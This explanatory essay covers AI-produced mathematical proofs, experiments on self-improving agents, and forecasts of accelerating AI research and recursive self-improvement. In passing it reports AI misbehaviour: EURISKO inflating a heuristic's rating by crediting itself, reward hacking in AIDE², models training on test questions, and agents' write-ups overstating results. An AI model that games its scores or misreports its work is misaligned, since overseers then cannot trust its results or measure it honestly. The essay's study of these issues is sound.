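Mathematicians who have commented on the results disagree about how much in them is new, and some recognized their own methods. In Proofs and Prompts, Roman Sauer describes a trick he has used several times, which replaces a geometric space with a related object from the study of dynamical systems. The trick and two papers that rely on it appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart." He still called the solutions "deeply creative."

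The result that caused the most excitement has a similar history. It states that the Riemann zeta function, which governs the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said in The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). Leech and colleagues rate its originality much lower than its importance. The paper presenting the result proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers survive a set of divisibility conditions, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. OpenAI said that this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it may have taken far more than three hours of computation.

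OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture relies on an idea that was new to Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years trying to prove the conjecture herself. The conjecture implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Proofs in this area often use a code, a way of writing down a solution so that a few spot checks will expose errors. Moshkovitz found that OpenAI's proof uses neither of the usual codes and "invents a completely new bizarre code," as her husband Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse*. She also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and still suspects that a proof with a more natural code may exist.

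Gowers had proposed a test for such cases in August. He would be convinced that models had reached human level on a much wider class of problems if they began to prove theorems by surprising methods that were hard to find by accident and that came to seem natural in hindsight. The new code passes the first part of the test. It can seem natural only if people understand it, and when Aaronson wrote, the day after the release, almost nobody understood any of the proofs.

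The two descriptions often fit the same result. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May used known tools from algebraic number theory to answer a question about points in the plane. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls the construction surprising and notes that experts had missed it. Gowers writes that experts were often amazed by a result at first, then decided that the approach was not so novel and that a suitable person could have found it with the right small hint. A strategy usually supplies that hint. A model that reliably finds the right combination of known tools can solve problems that people with the same tools can't.

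### Separating strategy from scale

None of the famous results came from an experiment that changed the strategy while keeping the model and the amount of computation fixed. Tsoukalas and colleagues came closest when they later tried simpler systems on the nine solved Erdős problems.

The basic agent runs several copies of a model that don't communicate with each other. Each copy edits its proof, reads Lean's error messages and, if it fails, records lessons for its next try. The full agent can also use AlphaProof, and it keeps a shared pool of proof sketches that other models rank by how promising they are.

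| System | Result on the nine problems |
|---|---|
| Full agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Solved all nine |
| Basic agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Solved all nine |
| Basic agent with a smaller Gemini model (two tested) | Solved none |
| AlphaProof alone, without practice on variants | Solved none |

None of the nine problems required the elaborate search strategy. The strategy cut costs by a factor of two to five on two of the harder problems, but roughly doubled them on most of the others. Changing the model had a much larger effect. But a stronger model knows more mathematics, makes fewer mistakes and may choose better approaches, and this comparison can't separate these effects. It also covers only problems that the full agent had already solved.

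Liu presents cases in which the organization of the work seems to matter more. GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, an already proved theorem in algebraic geometry, even with an expert guiding it. Pharos, a system that organizes agents running the same model into a research group, found one in 20 hours without help. Liu's checking system, in which one agent proposes possible errors and another confirms them, found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. However, Liu helped build these systems and selected the examples, and Pharos may have used more computation than the model it was compared with.

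Even a well-controlled comparison of this kind would not show how a model acquired its strategies. OpenAI says it had been training the Navier–Stokes model since August 28 and that training was still under way, but it doesn't say which tasks or rewards it used. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model learned its strategies from reinforcement learning with a fixed objective, from human mathematics in its training text, or from both.

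When a leading model produces what looks like a deep idea, nobody can be sure that it didn't adapt the idea from a paper. Gowers therefore suggests giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models that have seen less of the mathematical literature, and checking whether the problems they solve have anything in common.

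## Whether better problem solvers become better at improving AI

Much of AI research consists of interpreting noisy results and deciding when to drop an idea. The skill that lets a model settle open problems in mathematics could carry over to this work fully, partly or hardly at all, and researchers have begun to measure how much it does.

### The improver test

To check whether self-improvement is recursive, researchers can take a system as it was before and after it improved, give both versions the same system to work on and the same budget, and see which achieves more. Write G(M, A, B) for the gain that improver M achieves on system A with budget B. The new version M₁ passes this improver test against the old version M₀ if

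G(M₁, A, B) > G(M₀, A, B)

An agent's score can keep rising as it rewrites its own code even if it gets no better at improving agents, so that ability has to be tested separately. Suppose an agent that completes 40% of its tasks spends four weeks rewriting its own code, and its score rises each week, to 50%, 58%, 64% and 68%. Researchers then give the original agent and the final one a fresh copy of the 40% agent and a week each to improve it, and both raise its score to 50%. The final agent is much better at the tasks but no better at improving agents. Its score rose because the changes accumulated, as they would have if the original agent had made all of them.

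An agent can become better at improving AI even as its weekly gains shrink, because improvements usually get harder to find as a system gets better. The weekly gains in this example fall from 10 points to 4, but if the original agent could have added only 1 point in the fourth week, the later agent was the better improver. The two agents should therefore be compared from the same starting point.

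People often use "recursive self-improvement" for systems that have not been shown to get better at improving AI. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any loop in which each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) reports that the term often means full automation of AI research. A system could fit either description without getting better at improving AI.

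### EURISKO

Computer scientists tried to build programs that could improve their own problem-solving methods long before language models existed. In 1976, Douglas Lenat finished AM, a program that searched elementary mathematics for interesting concepts using about 250 rules of thumb, or heuristics. AM rediscovered prime numbers, then produced less and less of value. Lenat concluded that the heuristics suited AM's starting material but worked poorly on the concepts it later reached, and that AM couldn't write new heuristics.

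His next program, EURISKO, stored heuristics in the same format as its other concepts, so one heuristic could revise another. If a heuristic almost never applied, for example, another might propose a broader version of it. In 1981 Lenat entered EURISKO in a national tournament for a space-battle game in which players design fleets on a fixed budget. Its fleet of mostly slow, heavily armed ships won. The organizers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982.

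The wins don't show that EURISKO had become better at inventing heuristics. Lenat regularly went through its output, deleting heuristics he thought were bad and promoting ones he liked, and he credited himself with about 60% of the first win and the program with 40%. EURISKO could also rate heuristics highly for the wrong reasons. One got nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of creators of valuable discoveries.

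In 1984, Lenat and John Seely Brown argued that AM had worked because it represented mathematical concepts as very short programs. A small change to such a program often gives another meaningful concept, but the same kind of change to a long heuristic usually gives nonsense. EURISKO's format eased this problem, but progress still slowed, and Lenat came to believe that the program knew too little about the world. He spent most of the rest of his career on Cyc, a project to write down ordinary knowledge by hand.

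Current language models start with a great deal of general knowledge and can usually edit a long program without breaking it, so they don't have the main limitations that Lenat blamed for EURISKO's stall.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent built on a frozen language model. In each round, it picks an earlier version of the agent from an archive, has that version rewrite its own code, tests the result on programming tasks and adds it to the archive. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80 rounds, success rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 practice tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

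The improvement procedure included a fixed routine, written by people, that used the results to select which part of itself the agent should improve. The design also relied on the assumption that a better programmer is better at modifying itself, because both tasks involve writing code. That assumption gives no reason to expect that learning to grade essays would make an agent better at improving itself.

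Zhang and colleagues at Meta combined the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes into one program, which they call a hyperagent, and let it edit all of its own code. They ran it for 100 rounds on two tasks, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The hyperagent's accuracy at predicting acceptance rose from 0% to 71.0%, and its score on the robot task rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the researchers kept the part that makes the changes fixed, the scores reached only 0% and 0.213.

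They then ran a version of the improver test on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each improver had 50 rounds to produce a better grader and could not modify itself. The table gives the median gain over five runs.

| Improver | Grader it started from | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 points |
| Original | Evolved on the earlier jobs | 10 points |
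| Evolved on the earlier jobs | Original | 62 points |
| Evolved on the earlier jobs | Evolved on the earlier jobs | 63 points |

The evolved improver clearly passed, and the two middle rows show that almost none of its advantage came from starting with a better grader. It had written tools for tracking which changes raised scores, and a memory that stored earlier results and plans. In one memory entry, it noted that an earlier paper reviewer was accurate but too harsh, and proposed combining that reviewer with a more balanced one.

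The older design, the Darwin Gödel Machine, raised its scores but failed the transfer test. After people adapted its fixed routine to the two earlier jobs, it reached 59.0% on papers and 0.348 on robots, not significantly worse than the hyperagent. When Zhang and colleagues moved the resulting agents to mathematics grading, their median gain was zero.

The original grader scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the 62-point gain came only from fixing the format. In a separate experiment that started from a competent human-designed grader, 200 rounds with an evolved improver raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

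The advantage may also be temporary. After 200 rounds of self-modification, a hyperagent that began with the evolved improver reached 64.0% and one that began from scratch reached 61.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Starting with the evolved improver clearly saved time, but there is little evidence that it led to a better final result.

### Letting a model decide how to train itself

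The model inside a hyperagent never changes. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a model can learn to choose how to update its own weights. It builds on SEAL, a method in which a model reads a passage, writes training text about it, trains on that text and then answers questions without seeing the passage. People normally write the template that specifies what kind of text the model should produce, such as several rewrites of the passage or a list of its implications.

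Cheong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write the templates and choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. They then trained it on the templates that had worked best. In one version, the model also saw an archive of the best and worst earlier templates, to which the researchers had added four written by people.

| Source of the template | Accuracy at the start | Best accuracy | Accuracy after four rounds |
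|---|---|---|---|
| People: rewrite the passage | 50.3% | 50.3% | 40.7% |
| People: list implications | 20.3% | 27.9% | 27.4% |
| Model, without an archive | 26.3% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Model, with an archive | 4.4% | 45.1% | 36.5% |

With the archive, the model came close to the best human template but never beat it. The jump from 4.4% is less impressive than it looks, because much of it came from lowering a learning rate that the first template had set high enough to damage the model. The hyperagent's big gain also came from repairing a broken starting point.

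The model also stopped exploring. The similarity among the five templates it proposed in a round rose from 0.81 to 0.98 (1 means identical), and the templates converged on a blend of the two best human templates in the archive. Without the archive, similarity rose from 0.79 to about 0.92. Training on the winning templates made similar ones more likely, much as ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates a model on the solutions it already finds.

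*Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach, 2025) trains the skill of revision more directly. A model improves an earlier attempt by one step, and the training system saves the most informative intermediate attempts as new starting points. The trained models could keep improving their solutions for more steps than they had typically practised, on mathematics, tool use and machine-learning engineering. Some of these solutions are programs that train AI models, but the experiments did not test whether such a model would also be better at training its successor.

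### AIDE² and a competent starting point

The company Weco AI started from a much stronger agent. Its system, AIDE², has an inner agent that tries to improve code on AI research tasks, and an outer agent that rewrites the inner agent's code. The inner agent sees scores as it works, but the outer agent judges it by its scores on data it never sees. Every version of the inner agent gets the same amount of money for each task, so a higher score can't come from extra spending.

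Weco reported the system in July 2026, and Srikanth and colleagues published the full paper in September. Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, raising the score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's research agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates progress. If 100 versions were equally good and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 0.02, the best would look about 0.05 better than it was. But the final version also matched or beat Weco's agent on four outside benchmarks that were not used in the selection.

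Several of the accepted changes are search strategies. The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from one draft. The final agent keeps up to five approaches going, including cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and favors those that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Every five steps, it continues its best solution with a different approach. It also reads a short summary of past attempts instead of the full record, which shortened its prompts about 50-fold on two of the benchmarks and left money for more attempts.

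Some of the changes had no effect. One new rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but it never affected a choice in any of the outside tests. On a separate set of tasks, reward hacking fell from 55% to 32% of cases, although the outer agent had not been selecting for that, and nobody knows which changes caused the drop.

Srikanth and colleagues then ran the improver test, which they call an ignition test. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and had two outer agents separately improve it further. One was that agent itself, and the other was Weco's human-designed agent, which had produced it. Each outer agent had three runs of 50 steps. Final scores averaged 0.780 with the discovered agent as the outer agent and 0.782 with the human-designed one.

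The discovered agent got near its final score after roughly 20 steps and the human-designed agent after roughly 40. This might be a real advantage in speed, but three runs of each agent are weak evidence. If the two were equally good, all three runs of one would still come out ahead of all three runs of the other about 10% of the time. More runs would also take a long time. At the original pace of about one candidate every two hours, these six runs amount to roughly 24 days of work.

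The discovered agent had done at least as well as Weco's agent on two outside benchmarks, in machine-learning engineering and weather forecasting. It was a better researcher on those tasks, but nobody could show that it was better at improving research agents. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether better problem solvers become better at improving AI when the starting agent is already competent, but its result is inconclusive.

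### Agents that cling to their opening plan

Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into one that follows instructions and solves problems. The PostTrainBench benchmark gives agents ten hours and one GPU to post-train a small model. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,338 of these attempts to see how the agents used their time.

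Switching the training algorithm, the source of data or the sequence of training stages counted as a change of strategy. Everything else an agent changed, such as fixing bugs or adjusting the learning rate, counted as execution. Only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs, or 2.1%, involved a change of strategy. The opening plan depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually fine-tuned all of a model's weights, while OpenAI's Codex usually chose a method that takes less compute because it trains only a small number of parameters.

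Lim and colleagues express the cost of this habit with a simple decomposition. Let V be the score an agent reached, V₁ the best score possible with its opening strategy, and V* the best possible with any strategy. Then

V* − V = (V* − V₁) + (V₁ − V)

If V is 60, V₁ is 65 and V* is 80, the agent can gain at most 5 points by refining its plan. It can gain the other 15 only by trying a different plan.

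The researchers next tried to find out what the agents lacked. They gave Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and another agent to diagnose its models. With this help, it closed 75.1% of the average gap between the base model and the official trained version, compared with 48.6% without it, though it used far more tokens. It followed all 22 of the other agent's suggestions about execution but none of the 21 about strategy. In one case, it wrote a program for reinforcement learning, as the other agent had recommended, but never ran it.

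A person could get the agent to change its approach. When the researchers restarted a completed run partway through and told the agent to switch to a named alternative, it finished ahead of its original run on all three benchmarks, by as much as 17.44 points. When they only asked it to reconsider, it kept its plan every time. When a reviewer changed the plan before training began, the agent carried out the new plan competently but then stuck to that plan instead.

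The comparison favors the human instructions somewhat, because the researchers chose when to intervene and what the alternative would be, and tried this on only one run per benchmark. They also used Opus 4.6 because newer models gave erratic results or trained on the test questions. Still, the agents behaved much like the unsuccessful problem solvers Schoenfeld described.

Software around the model can force it to consider alternatives. *TrainExplorer* (2026) uses scientific papers to list possible training strategies, then changes one component at a time to show the effect of each change. It scored 39.02 on PostTrainBench, 7.32 points more than Claude Code with the same model. People designed the procedure that made the agent explore, so the result doesn't show that the model had learned to explore on its own.

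### New methods and open questions

Choosing among known training methods is easier than inventing one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested invention. Agents had to find a new method that improved a model as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. People had developed this technique too recently for the models behind the agents to have seen it.

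GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. If the human method raised a score from 50 to 60, the models' methods would raise it to 51.5 and 50.2. The agents' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully match the human method. They had already been exposed to that method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

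This result covers only one method, and a model that fails to match a good recent paper can still be useful in research. But it contrasts sharply with mathematics, where two months earlier mathematicians had credited GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with one of the leads in their solution of Crouzeix's conjecture.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the target score. They gave agents running Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional GPU credit. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

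The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial research directions closely resembled those of the original authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, treated the weak negative results as real findings, and abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours. Neither fundamentally changed its approach after that, although each used less than half of its model budget. The agents had AI reviewers assess their drafts. The reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

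Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are too few to represent all of AI research. But the agents' failure to abandon unpromising directions agrees with what Lim and colleagues found in a much larger set of attempts.

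### How the evidence follows the checker

Two surveys from 2026 reach similar conclusions from a much wider literature. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers by what each system improves and by how much of the loop runs without people. PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary (2026) of their survey sets out a ranking of the checks that decide whether a change counts as an improvement:

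1. Formal checkers, such as software that verifies proofs, accept only valid results.
2. Running the code shows whether it passes its tests, but the tests may miss errors.
3. Trained judges, such as a model that scores answers, are limited by their own ability.
4. A model's own signals, such as its confidence, are the least reliable.

The evidence for self-improvement tends to be strongest at the top of this list and weakest at the bottom. Chen and colleagues present this as a pattern in the literature, not a measured law. The systems that have produced useful results for AI development, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, search for programs that an automatic evaluator can score. Checking has not kept pace with AI agents' broader scientific work. In one integrity test of seven models, 34.2% of cases ended in failure.

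*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. It finds no proof that this process reliably speeds up, and it identifies the quality of feedback as a central constraint. The hyperagent fits this description, since it passed the improver test on a task where the researchers could compare every grade with an expert's.

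However, good checks are not enough by themselves. The agents in Epoch AI's test could measure what their training methods achieved and still found little, and the post-training agents kept their opening plans even when the scores were close to zero. A score also may not expose a poor strategy, because it can rise as the agent tunes that strategy. PyTorchKR's list of the survey's failure modes includes a loop that gets stuck in one way of framing its task, which the loop's own metric can't detect.

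## What this means for forecasts of recursive self-improvement

The improver test compares two versions of a single system. Forecasters are trying to predict how fast AI research as a whole will go once AI systems do much of it, and whether it will keep getting faster.

### The growth model

Forecasters usually start from an equation that economists use for fields where new ideas get harder to find. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

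growth rate of A ∝ E^λ × A^(−β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI systems do it, E rises with A, because better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, or more capable ones. When E is proportional to A, the equation becomes

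growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Progress then speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) define r as the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done to date doubles. In their toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and in the calculation efficiency becomes infinite after eight months, though real software would reach physical limits first.

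Ignoring duplicated work, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month and r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even in that case, all five doublings give about a 30-fold improvement in under a year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to current progress. Progress can therefore look impressive for quite a while even as it slows.

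### How far one strategy can go

Suppose an AI system learns a reasoning strategy that doubles its output as a researcher. In time, the extra research produces r further doublings of software quality. Those produce r² more, and so on. For r below 1, the total number of doublings is

1 + r + r² + r³ + ... = 1/(1 − r)

| r | Total doublings | Final factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 32 |
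| 0.9 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

The final factor compares the system with what it would have been on the same date without the strategy. With r at 0.5, the system eventually becomes four times as good. In the growth model, software keeps improving even when r is below 1, though more and more slowly, so the factor does not cap progress.

Small differences in r have a large effect when r is near 1. A forecaster who can't tell whether r is 0.8 or 0.9 also can't tell whether the strategy yields a 32-fold or a 1,000-fold gain.

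The final factor also depends on the size of the first gain. A strategy that doubles a model's success in mathematics may improve its work on AI much less. If it raises research output by only 15%, the first gain is about a fifth of a doubling, and every later term in the series shrinks in proportion. With r at 0.8, the final factor is then 2 instead of 32.

The series also leaves out how long each round of feedback takes. If each round takes six months, ten rounds take five years. With r at 0.8, those ten rounds bring the factor to about 22, and the rest of the gain comes later.

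### Estimating r

Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms improved in the past with how fast the research behind them grew. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI put r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson then adjust upward for improvements not captured in these estimates. Their best guess is roughly 1 to 4, with high uncertainty.

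One of those adjustments concerns learned strategies directly. Fine-tuning and the software around a model multiply the benefits of better training algorithms, and Eth and Davidson think counting them could as much as double r. They cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that such enhancements were equivalent to a threefold increase in training compute each year. But if developers can get the gain from learned strategies only once, this adjustment makes the estimate of r too high for the years afterward.

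The historical data have another weakness, which is that computing power grew quickly throughout the period. More computers allow more experiments, so some of the progress credited to researchers may belong to hardware. Suppose research input depends on labor L and compute K as

L^0.55 × K^0.45

a split that Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If AI multiplies the labor while compute stays fixed, only 0.55 of the original returns remain, and r has to exceed about 1.8 for progress to accelerate. Some critics, judging by how AI companies divide their spending, put compute's share nearer two-thirds. That raises the threshold to 3 and leaves only the top of Eth and Davidson's range above it.

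Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same hardware. This helps if small experiments are informative. But if a new method has to work at the scale of the best current models, experiments grow with the models, and much of that reduction is lost.

Training time is another limit. Software can't double in quality every five days if each doubling requires a new model that takes three months to train. Eth and Davidson expect training runs to get shorter as algorithms improve. An agent can adopt strategy notes and changes to the surrounding software within minutes, without waiting for a training run, but the gains from notes in the frozen-weight experiments were mostly modest.

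Davidson and Houlden built a simulation that includes several of these complications. Besides r, its results depend on the initial speed-up from automating research, how quickly parallel work stops helping, and how far software is from its ultimate limits, a distance nobody can yet measure.

### If learned strategies are a one-time gain

Reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities that a model already acquired from its training text. The best evidence comes from the steering experiments of Venhoff and colleagues, which suggest that base models mostly need to learn when to use habits they already have. If so, there is less left to bring out once a model uses those habits well, and A in the growth model would jump once and then grow much as before.

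Studies of how reinforcement learning scales offer some support. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to measure how performance depends on training compute C. They fitted an S-shaped curve, in which the share of the possible gain that a model has achieved is

1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C_mid is the compute needed for half of the gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. If B is 1, ten times C_mid gives 91% of the gain and a hundred times gives 99%. The curve accurately predicted the results of a much longer run. Most changes to the training method affected how quickly performance approached its ceiling, but some changed the ceiling.

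A ceiling of this kind applies to one training method and one set of problems. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so the curve has to flatten somewhere, but a developer can start a new curve with harder problems or a better base model. The finding, like Chen and colleagues' work on overtraining, is therefore evidence against the idea that a company can keep improving a model just by running the same training for longer, but it is much weaker evidence about what new methods could add.

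In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord read OpenAI's published charts for o1, an early reasoning model, as showing that using 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning produced about the same improvement as giving the model 100 times as much thinking time per question. He argues that companies could afford such increases at first because they were spending so little on this training. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as the original training, multiplying it by 100 only about doubles the total. Multiplying it by another 10 multiplies the total by 5.5.

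Popst, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, applies similar reasoning to the recent speed-up in AI progress. Companies may be scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point, which would cause a temporary acceleration even if AI gave researchers no help. Popst adds that capabilities began improving faster at least 18 months before coding agents were much use to researchers.

### If strategies lead to more strategies

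A learned strategy could instead make the next one easier to find. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments with invented functions, one learned skill gave access to many new problems. There is more direct evidence from the evolved hyperagent, which passed the improver test on a task it had never seen. If results like that hold for agents that start out competent, strategies would raise research output repeatedly, and r would be higher than the history of human research suggests.

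Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson debated this possibility in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence rests on a small number of deep, general methods. He argued that human brains differ from chimpanzee brains in fairly limited ways, yet only humans build rockets. He concluded that an AI that discovered such methods and applied them to its own design could improve very quickly, perhaps within a single project.

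Hanson thought that most ability comes from a lot of specific knowledge and tools, each acquired through work. On that view, improving one tool does little for the others, progress comes from many contributors who trade and copy, and no single project is likely to race ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson cited the lesson about missing knowledge that Lenat drew from EURISKO.

Yudkowsky's view suggests a high r in the growth model, because a deep method speeds up the search for the next one. Hanson's view suggests a lower r, because each discovery leaves most of the remaining work as hard as before.

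Later results give some support to both views. A single OpenAI model produced most of the October results in mathematics and computer science, which suggests that each subject doesn't need a separate tool. But such models first learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and agents still benefit from expert-written skills. General methods seem to work very well when combined with a large stock of knowledge. It is still unclear how much new knowledge, and how many experiments, the next improvement in AI will require.

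### If checking and compute set the pace

With better strategies, agents might produce good ideas faster than anyone can test them. Suppose agents propose ten times as many ideas, but people and computers can evaluate only twice as many. Then useful research effort at most doubles. In the growth model, E stops rising in proportion to A, and a high r no longer guarantees acceleration.

Kwa's analysis of Anthropic shows how much of a gain can disappear on the way. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI doesn't speed up the other half. In a standard economic model of production, their output then rises by

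8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Overall progress also depends on compute. Under Greenblatt's split between labor and compute, multiplying labor by 2.8 speeds up research by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, so an eightfold increase in code less than doubles the speed of research.

Kwa finds that the middle figure stays between about 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about how easily code can substitute for other work. But researcher output rises only about 1.8 to 2.1 times if AI needs 1.83 times as many lines of code for the same job and speeds up important code less than routine code. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with some of the modeling.

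Compute is also growing, and Kwa estimates that it currently triples every year. On the same split, this multiplies effective research input by about 1.6 each year with no help from AI labor. A forecast that assumes fixed hardware can therefore be too slow, even if its value of r is right.

Tests of whole research projects provide the strongest evidence that evaluation and judgment hold research back. In Epoch AI's test, the agents fell far short of the human method, and neither a shortage of compute nor a weak checker explains the gap very well.

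### OpenAI's measurements

Companies have begun to publish figures on their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than humans. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

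These figures measure how much work agents do, not how much that work helps. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its compute supply had also grown a great deal. Very little of the text the agents produced was high-level planning. Agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

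OpenAI published further results in November under the same main title. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

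Doubling an agent's success rate doesn't double the speed of research. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person has to redo every failure from scratch. At a 23% success rate, handing over the task cuts the average time only slightly, to 2.8 hours. At 46%, the average falls to 2.1 hours, which makes the person about 1.4 times as fast on that kind of task as they would be without the agent. The benefit is larger if checking is quick or a failed attempt is partly usable.

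The trend is also hard to interpret because researchers decide which tasks to give agents. If they learn to avoid tasks that agents usually fail, the success rate rises even when the agents haven't improved. If they hand over harder tasks as their confidence grows, the rate understates the improvement. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

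OpenAI says the agents are meaningfully accelerating its research but doesn't expect overall progress to rise as fast as these measures. As agents take over the tasks that are easiest to automate, people spend more of their time on the remaining tasks, which then limit how fast the research moves. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development in November, when the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents.

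In August, OpenAI introduced safety restrictions on where its researchers could run its Astra models. The compute that affected training workloads used on those models fell by 59.2% in a week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. This showed how valuable compute is to OpenAI's researchers, who evidently had plenty of experiments waiting to run.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

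METR tried to measure how fast a company's models are improving, which matters more. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

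METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The calculation uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

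Adding models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone, and that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

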